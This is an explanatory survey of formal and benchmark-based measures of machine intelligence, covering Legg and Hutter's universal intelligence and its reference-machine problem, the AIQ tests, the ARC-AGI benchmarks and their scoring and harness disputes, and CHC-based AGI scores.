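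The complexities depend on the computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The same task can take one instruction in one programming language and a page of code in another. Switching to a machine that has a built-in instruction for slides but none for buttons could swap the complexities of those two games.

| Environment | Bits on the old machine | Weight | Bits on the new machine | Weight |
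|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 2 | 0.250 | 5 | 0.031 |
| Alternation | 3 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Slide | 5 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.250 |
| **Generalist's score** | | **0.203** | | **0.203** |
| **Specialist's score** | | **0.250** | | **0.031** |

Neither agent has changed at all, but the specialist has gone from first place to a score less than a sixth of the generalist's.

The invariance theorem limits this problem for Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it has a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to any complexity. If the translator is 100 bits long and the object is a billion bits long, the difference is negligible. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, complexity is in the exponent, so three extra bits cut the weight of the button game to an eighth, and a 100-bit translator can divide a weight by about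 10³⁰.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change how agents compare. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, and they found that the ranking of their imaginary agents didn't change much across natural choices of machine.

### Rigged reference machines

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the problem was much worse in theory. For any computable way of behaving, however foolish, they built a reference machine on which AIXI would keep behaving that way.

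For example, the machine can be rigged to make AIXI do nothing. On that machine, a very short program describes a world that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else, a state Leike and Hutter call hell. AIXI weights worlds by simplicity, so it gives this one a high probability. As long as doing nothing brings a modest reward, AIXI does not risk trying anything else, so it never collects evidence that other actions don't lead to hell.

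They describe a case in which the agent predicts a sequence of zeros and ones and earns a reward for each correct guess. A rigged machine can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third guess right, while tossing a coin would get about half right.

For any reference machine used for scoring, AIXI can be built on another reference machine that makes it score close to the lowest possible score. A tester can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose a different reference machine for scoring, so that AIXI scores close to the lowest possible score and some other agent scores close to the highest. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it a score very close to the highest possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

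They also show that a program can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table, if the table covers enough moves that later rewards hardly matter. The table would be absurdly large, like the set of stored conversations in Ned Block's machine.

A bad starting assumption can do more lasting harm to AIXI than to a pure predictor. A predictor sees the next item in a sequence whatever it guessed, so a bad assumption causes only a limited number of errors. AIXI sees only the results of its own actions, so it may never see the evidence that would correct the assumption. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn alongside one another, still reports that a bad choice of weights can stop AIXI from ever converging on the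 best behaviour.

These machines are contrived, but there is no agreed good machine to compare them with. We can reject a broken thermometer because its readings differ from those of good ones. A tester might require the reference machine to have short translators to and from some ordinary computer, but Leike and Hutter answer that this only moves the choice to the ordinary computer. Their figures suggest the rule would also be too lenient. If AIXI abandons its policy only when expected reward falls below 0.01, the rigged machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction gets longer as the policy gets more complicated, but it can be short for "do nothing", which is about as simple as a policy can be.

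So the formula doesn't remove the need to choose problems. A tester who picks a reference machine also picks the weights, though it is hard to see which problems they favour. All the machines a sensible person would pick may give similar rankings, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### AIQ: a test made of random programs

Legg and Veness built a version that runs on an ordinary computer and named it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine runs BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols. A BF program moves a pointer along a tape of cells, raises or lowers the number in a cell, reads input, writes output and repeats loops. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random value, so that some environments would involve chance. The test then works like this:

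1. Draw symbols at random until the end-of-program symbol comes up. The resulting program is an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, in just the proportion that the formula requires, so nobody has to calculate any complexities.
2. Delete pointless code, such as a move right followed at once by a move left. Throw the program away if it never reads the agent's actions or never writes anything.
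3. On each turn, give the program the agent's latest action and its earlier ones, and run it. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation.
4. Discard the program if it needs more than 1,000 computation steps on any turn. Some programs never finish, and no method can always tell which ones. About 90 percent stay within the limit.
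5. Run each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed. A random agent therefore averages zero.
6. Average the agent's results over all the programs.

The final step is simply

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i},$$

where *N* is the number of programs and the term inside the sum is the reward that the agent collected from program *p*ᵢ.

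One of the simplest possible environments is a two-symbol program that reads the agent's action and writes it out as the reward. With five possible actions, an agent that always picks the highest gets a reward of 100 every turn. When the signs of the rewards are reversed, the agent has to discover that the lowest action is now best. A random agent gains in one run about as much as it loses in the other. Longer programs soon become hard to understand, and when Legg and Veness looked through a sample, many environments of around 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible.

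They tested six agents, each on 10,000 programs except MC-AIXI, which was slow. After 100,000 turns per program, the agents ranked in the expected order.

| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action, and scores zero |
| Freq | Picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-run value of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, and also credits earlier actions for later rewards |
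| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Builds a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as a rough approximation to AIXI |

MC-AIXI lost its lead when the runs were shorter, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Giving it more simulations per move raised its score every time.

Legg and Veness also tested versions of the reference machine with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, with the order of reward and observation swapped, and with a higher limit on computation. The ranking stayed broadly the same. This is mildly reassuring about the reference machine, but every variant was still BF. They note that a machine resembling the language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. The expected order also doesn't prove that AIQ measures intelligence, because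 the expectation came largely from the theory behind the test, and MC-AIXI approximates the agent that the theory defines as best.

Vadinský's *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the experiment. The scores of Freq and the three Q agents matched the original results well, but MC-AIXI's scores differed. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect, contrary to what Legg and Veness had reported. Vadinský judged the test reliable on the whole but sensitive to its settings and dependent on its reference machine. The differences between agents were small, perhaps because the environments are too simple to separate them further. Even so, Vadinský's *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018) rated AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence then available.

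### People against Q-learning

AIQ compared programs, but a group around José Hernández-Orallo in Valencia wanted a test that people could take as well. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an "anytime" intelligence test, which a tester can stop at any moment and still get a score. The score becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adapts to the level of whoever is taking it and can take speed into account. It also gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do.

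Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also restricted the environments. A random agent must average zero reward in each one, and no action may leave the agent stuck with the same reward forever. The second restriction makes a short test more informative, because a stuck agent's later actions reveal nothing about its ability. It also excludes the "hells", inescapable states of minimal reward, that Leike and Hutter later used to make AIXI perform badly. But it prevents the test from measuring caution about irreversible mistakes, which is a large part of good judgement in real life.

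In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built a simplified version and gave it to 20 members of a university department, aged 20 to 50, and to Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it after every reward.

The player moves around a small set of cells with random connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around the same cells, each repeating a fixed pattern of moves. Good leaves positive rewards behind and Evil leaves negative ones, but the player doesn't know which character is which. There are seven exercises, from three cells and 20 moves up to nine cells and 80 moves. A person takes about 20 minutes to make all 350 moves. To avoid favouring people, the researchers drew everything with neutral symbols, avoiding ones like a skull and crossbones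 for Evil.

On a scale where a random player averages 0 and the maximum is 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. If the two were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that big about half the time, so the test showed no meaningful difference. The test still measured something systematic, because both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

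The result is a little weaker than it looks because only twenty people took part, and because the researchers tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept one that suited this kind of problem. But a test of general intelligence ought to show a huge gap between a university researcher and Q-learning, which just stores what it learns in a table of numbers, and even a small sample would have revealed that gap. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't regard Q-learning as very intelligent and thought their test was probably not general enough. They add that a test can work for people and for machines separately and still fail to place both on one scale.

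Legg and Veness suspected that the environments were to blame, because algorithms are well suited to simple random patterns and people aren't. That seems right, and the problem isn't limited to this test. People handle new problems by using what they know about objects, language and each other. The Valencia test deliberately removed all of that for fairness. Weighting environments by simplicity is principled, but environments built at random from simple parts are very different from the problems people face. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people might score lower on universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

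Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people are specialists, a score that can't separate people from Q-learning is of little use for judging whether a machine can handle the range of problems people can. Legg and Veness considered a reference machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and basic physics, so that problems common in life would be common in the test. They started with BF because a realistic machine would be far harder to build. Someone would also have to decide which features of the world matter.

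### Volume instead of a sum

More recently, *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) reuses the abbreviation for a different method, which takes existing tests and tries to calculate how much each one adds. Pereyda and Holder object that random sampling seldom produces a complex problem, and that random programs need not have anything to do with real ones. They also object to language model benchmarks that average the scores on many tasks, because ten near-copies of one task then count ten times.

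Their method places each test at a point in space. The point's distance from the origin is the test's complexity, and its direction depends on how much the test differs from the others. To estimate complexity, they train many neural networks of different sizes and find the smallest one that reaches each level of performance. To estimate how different two tests are, they mix the two in varying proportions and retrain a system on each mixture. If performance on the mixtures falls on a straight line between performance on the two tests alone, they treat the tests as similar.

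The point for a test *μ* then moves towards the origin according to how well the agent *π* does on it:

$$I_\mu^\pi = \hat{s}(\mu)\, c(\mu)\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where *ŝ* is the direction, *c* is the complexity and *V* is the agent's performance, from 0 to 1. The score is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all these points and the origin.

Suppose there are two unrelated tests, each with complexity 1, so that their points lie at right angles. A perfect agent's points form a triangle with the origin, with area 0.5. An agent that gets 0.5 on both tests has an area of 0.125. A specialist that is perfect on one test and gets nothing on the other has a flat line with no area, so it scores zero. The last two agents have the same average, but the volume favours the generalist, while Legg and Hutter's sum could favour the specialist. The rule is harsh, though, because an agent that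 is perfect on five of six unrelated tests and gets nothing on the sixth also scores zero.

Pereyda and Holder tried this on four image-classification datasets and two pole-balancing tasks. These six tests covered only about two dimensions, so they are far from a test of general ability. When the researchers weakened neural networks by removing parts of them, the score tracked the damage more steadily than average performance did, at least until the networks were large enough to do the tasks well. In a separate trial on 16 altered versions of a pole-balancing task, single-layer networks had respectable average performance but almost no volume, which suggests that they did well only on versions that were easy or alike.

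A comparison of five pole-balancing systems is less convincing. The baseline system, which could not adapt to changes in the task, ranked last by average score but higher by volume. Pereyda and Holder take this as a sign that some of the other systems generalise less well than expected. But the comparison used only three versions of the task, so the change in ranking could as easily be a quirk of the scoring.

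This approach also has a new form of the reference machine problem, because the distances between tests depend on which systems the researchers train to measure them. A different set of networks could give a different map. Pereyda and Holder acknowledge this and say that finding a measure of difference that doesn't depend on the agents is still an open problem.

Pereyda and Holder leave large modern systems to future work. Adding language models would take a lot of computation, because placing a benchmark on the map means training networks of many sizes on every task and comparing tasks in pairs. A benchmark with 100 tasks has 4,950 pairs, and each pair needs retraining at several mixtures. They propose measuring each task against only some of the others, and they found that the error from doing so falls quickly as the number of tests grows.

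## Scoring how efficiently a system learns new skills

A score on a chosen task shows what a system can do, but not how it gained that ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill is therefore a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it as far as they like by writing their own knowledge into a program or training it on enormous amounts of data. The resulting system may be superb at the task and unable to learn anything else. The paper proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and what it experiences.

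Like Wang, Chollet thinks that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Researchers sometimes complain that critics stop calling a machine's achievement intelligent once they know how the machine works. Chollet replies that in such cases the intelligence belongs to the researchers who wrote the program. In his view, a task can show that a machine is intelligent only if the task is to learn many other tasks.

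### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Priors are what a system already knows about a task when it starts. Experience is the useful information it then gets from examples or practice. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that its examples don't give away, so it is high when the test situations differ a lot from the ones it practised on. Chollet expresses all three as shares of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, as in Kolmogorov complexity. His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. For one task and one course of training, it comes down to

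$$I = \frac{\theta \cdot GD}{P + E},$$

where *θ* is the level of skill the system reaches, *GD* is the generalisation difficulty, *P* is its priors and *E* is its experience.

Suppose two programs learn to read a newly invented alphabet of ten letters, and both identify 90 percent of letters correctly. One saw 10 labelled examples and the other saw 10 million. They would get the same mark on an ordinary test, but per example the first program is a million times more efficient. Chollet's formula would make the gap smaller, because only new information counts as experience and ten million pictures of ten letters are repetitive. The gap could even disappear if the first program's designer had written the shape of every letter into its code, because the program would have started with large priors and needed the examples only to match names to shapes. If the test reused the pictures that the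 second program trained on, that program's generalisation difficulty and score would both be zero.

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one is uncomputable, and nobody can list everything a large model already knows. Chollet instead designed a test that tries to keep these quantities equal for everyone. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising one helps little with the next puzzle. The puzzles require only "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood, such as the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves. The Valencia test left such knowledge out, but Chollet kept a short list of it.

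*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's paper, includes the objection that the broad everyday idea of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to learning efficiency, although such efficiency is surely one sign of it. The objection seems right, because a machine that had already mastered everything people do would be extremely capable even if it learned slowly, yet Chollet's formula would give it a lower score for learning slowly.

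### From coloured grids to games

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and its first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. A puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. In a simple made-up example, the first grid of each pair has several grey shapes on a black background. In the second grid, the largest shape is red and the others are gone. After three such pairs, the solver gets a new grid with six grey shapes and must produce the matching second grid, cell by cell. Most people see the rule quickly. A first-time solver needs the ideas of "object" and "largest", but no language or facts about the world.

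ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but requires deeper reasoning. A puzzle may combine several rules, require the solver to apply them in a certain order, or use a shape as a symbol. In the made-up example, a small coloured mark in the corner might now show which colour to paint the largest shape, and the solver might have to rotate the shape first. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

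ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, had a studio build them. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Players are told only that this is a game and the goal is to win.

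A game might open with a small blue square in a maze. The player presses a key and the square moves left. When the square touches a yellow tile, a pattern at the edge of the screen rotates. After a few more tries, the player guesses that the pattern has to match another one beside a door. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan a route to it. In the grid puzzles, by contrast, the examples supplied all the evidence and the goal was always the same.

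The studio also tried to make the games differ from one another. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. To limit success by luck, it required that random attempts at a level succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the easy opening levels.

### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. A system that tries everything needs many moves, while one that understands the game needs few. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

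$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

where *h*ₗ is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a*ₗ is the number the system took. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the square after the cap, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the text of that paper and ARC Prize's documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.

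Later levels are harder, so they count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a game has *n* levels and the system completes the first *k*, its score for the game is

$$G = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term stops a system from using very fast early levels to make up for levels it never finished. The final result is the average over all games.

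For example, suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on each of five levels. A system finishes the first four in 20, 20, 40 and 25 actions and fails the last. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.64 and 0. The weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 2.56 = 6.31 out of 15, so the system gets 42 percent despite finishing four of the five levels.

ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level, because long runs are expensive. This has little effect on the system's score, since a level finished that slowly would earn only 4 percent.

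To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play in a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each. The baseline for a level is the upper median of those who completed it, or the third best out of four or five. Until April, the baseline was the second-best player, and no level could score more than 100 percent. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons why these rules changed. On one level, the number of moves a player needed could depend on a lucky early choice, so one lucky run could set the baseline for everyone. The cap also meant that a player who beat the baseline on every level but one couldn't reach 100 percent overall.

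ARC Prize describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, which means only that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, and on one game only 2 of 14 players finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent under the official rule. Commentators have still taken the 100 percent figure to describe ordinary people. Alberto, for example, wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90 percent.

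*momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100 percent for humans and under 1 percent for machines "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its method to get a striking result. The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed, and squaring pushes any slow solver's score towards zero. This is a fair objection to the headline, but it matters less for comparisons between machines, since the same rule applies to all of them.

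ARC-AGI-2 has a similar problem, because its human score of 100 percent is what a group can achieve together. ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that the average person scored 66 percent, and that the combined answers of five to ten people would include all the correct ones. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the listed human score should be about 53 percent.

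### The scores

In 2020, the winner of the first ARC competition solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the best competition entry had reached 55.5 percent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when given 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Several models from different companies now score 98.5 percent.

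ARC-AGI-2 was much harder at first. The released version of o3, which differed from the preview, scored 3 percent in May 2025. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* used this as evidence against AGI arriving very soon. By the end of the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had ARC Prize's top verified score for a commercial model, 37.6 percent. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent in November.

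Progress on ARC-AGI-3 took months instead of years. The table gives scores on hidden games, with the standard harness (the software through which a model takes a test) and with settings from the model's maker.

| 2026 | System | Standard harness | Maker's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
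| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. The GPT-5.5 figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the standard-harness figures for November are from posts that month by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. ARC Prize's table lists 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the score is so far above 79 that it presumably came from Anthropic's own settings.

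The newest results come from ARC Prize's annual competition, which requires entries to be open source and run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a threshold nobody had reached in the previous two years. Yi-Chia Chen's entry led with 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent for the 2025 winner. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it took the first Grand Prize.

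Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent. It had won a 2025 preview contest with 12.58 percent, using a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen. People designed these entries for the test, so the scores reflect the designers' ingenuity as well as the machines' learning.

### Why the harness changes the score

At launch, ARC Prize decided to test every model with the same short prompt and no special tools, because a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search its record of past moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize then built as much human help as possible into a harness to show how far such help could go. That harness scored 95.3 percent on the public games, according to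 ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

A bare harness can also distort the result. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten Pokémon FireRed, did badly at simple puzzle games. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 screens at once.

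The researchers then let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarise old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Its earlier score of 7.8 percent was on a different, hidden set of games, so only the comparison with 13.3 percent isolates the effect of the settings.

Chollet accepted much of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He accepted that settings would then differ between companies, as long as they reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the Provider Adapter harness, the company's software preserves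 the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, it scored 38.6 percent at medium effort and 62.7 percent at maximum. With the adapter, it scored about 98 percent at both. More thinking apparently makes up for some of the memory lost in the Standard harness, but not all of it. Maximum effort was also cheaper in that harness, at about 26,000 dollars compared with 48,000 at medium, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

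The harness can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 79 to 70.3 percent in the Standard harness, but Astra scored higher with the makers' settings. The adapter is better for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness makes it easier to compare models with one another, although it penalises any model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning.

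People also see the game as a picture, while models get a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines ARC-AGI-3 scores. ARC Prize had concluded the opposite from the Duke result, reasoning that a model that could win with the right strategy must be able to read the screen. That inference is weak because the Duke harness let the model write code to transform what it saw, and that code could have done some of the perceiving.

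### Did the models learn to learn, or learn the test?

ARC Prize itself believes that models partly learned the grid puzzles in training, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle will look much like one the model has already seen. In Chollet's formula, this training raises priors and experience and lowers generalisation difficulty, so a score of 98.5 percent counts for less than the same score without it.

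*ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on grids of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those colours match ARC's code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show that Google trained it on millions of imitation puzzles, because the public ARC puzzles are widely available online.

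Smaller models give stronger evidence that a high score on the grid puzzles does not reflect a general ability to learn. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games that people with no training can work out. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.82 percent on ARC-AGI-3. *PotARCin* (2026) examines the same doubt within ARC-AGI-1 by testing whether a model that has inferred a puzzle's rule can reuse it in closely related problems.

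Some of the progress was still real. ARC Prize notes that language models that answer without reasoning first still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, despite years of training on ever more data. Scores jumped when models began to reason before answering, and the same kind of model went on to write software well. In March 2026, ARC Prize argued that these models could reason only in areas where they had plenty of knowledge and a reliable way to check answers during training, and that human reasoning has no such limit.

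The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to explain as prior practice. The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, and the adapter that took GPT-6 Astra to 99.9 percent contains no strategies for playing them. The models also put the games into formal notation, which they would not need to do if they were recalling answers. ARC Prize examined Astra's runs and found that it wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had already started to translate games into algebra.

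But a developer could still train a model on thousands of imitation games, and ARC Prize cannot inspect the training. It monitors the gap between scores on public and hidden games, because a change in the gap may mean that the hidden games have leaked. For now, the gap is hard to interpret because ARC Prize contradicts itself about which games are harder. The paper describes the public games as easier, while the ARC Prize testing policy describes them as harder than the hidden set it uses for commercial models.

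Counting only moves also hides a large difference between people and machines, since a model can think for as long as it likes before each move without lowering its score. Astra's best run cost about 19,000 dollars for 55 games, or roughly 340 dollars a game. Human testers were paid about 130 dollars for a session of around nine games, plus five dollars for each one they solved. Chollet's paper discusses efficiency in computation, time and energy, and Astra's lead over people might shrink or disappear on any of these measures. The move count does show that Astra needs less evidence from the game than a typical successful player, which is close to what Chollet meant by experience within a task.

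By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had met ARC Prize's condition for beating the test by matching human efficiency on games it had never seen. But ARC Prize defines AGI more broadly, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and small games with a definite way to win cover few of those skills. Under this definition, passing a test can never prove that a system is AGI, but failing at something people find easy should count heavily against it. Even then, testers first have to check whether the harness contributed to the failure, since GPT-5.6 Sol's July score of 7.8 percent partly measured how well it could play without its memory.

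## Scoring a system against human mental abilities

Chollet's puzzles and games test how well a system learns something unfamiliar, which is only one human mental ability. Psychologists have measured others, from vocabulary to reaction time, for more than a century, and several research groups now use their categories to test machines. These tests produce a list of strengths and weaknesses, and much of the disagreement is about how to turn that list into one number.

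### The g factor and the CHC model

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that this holds even for tests that seem to have little in common, and proposed that a single variable, general intelligence or *g*, explains it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence since then. Researchers estimate *g* by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation in scores between people. This combination, the first principal component, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation. Estimates of *g* from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts school results, job performance and health.

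None of this proves that the brain has a single power called *g*. Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, pointed out in 1916 that if each test draws on many small processes, and any two tests share some of them, the scores will correlate even without a single power. On this view *g* summarises the scores without causing them, much as a stock market index summarises share prices.

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model arranges mental abilities in three layers. The top layer is *g*. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as short-term memory and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze by eye. Psychologists worked out the layers by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together. Almost all major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow the model, at least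 implicitly.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC into a score out of 100 for machines. This is the definition mentioned earlier, which requires a machine to match a well-educated adult on every broad ability. Kevin McGrew, who has done much to develop CHC, is a coauthor. His own list has 16 broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). The AGI score leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and reorganises the rest into ten areas. Each area is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

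| Area | Items and their points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
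| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding made-up answers 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
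| Speed | Ten items, including reading, writing, arithmetic and reaction time, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The items describe tasks and give examples, but there is no fixed set of questions. To test long-term storage, a grader might ask the system for an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day, or for the ending of a draft novel from the day before. To test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, a grader might describe Mary buying a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and ask whether she is likely to know. To test whether the system makes up answers, a grader might ask about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, and the system should reply that there wasn't one. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, where the system has to sort cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right.

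Hendrycks and colleagues chose this form so that the measure would outlast any one benchmark. A grader can use the best tests available at the time, and a high score on one dataset doesn't prove that a system can do the task. They also advise rewording questions, in case a company has trained its model on something very similar. Because the method is flexible, two graders can give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. Anyone can use the method on any system, even one as old as ELIZA.

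GPT-5 scored very unevenly, earning 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Demis Hassabis describes the same pattern in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). A Google DeepMind model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet such models also made mistakes on elementary maths questions. He also wanted models to keep learning after release, but said in February 2026 that they were still "kind of frozen and put out into the world".

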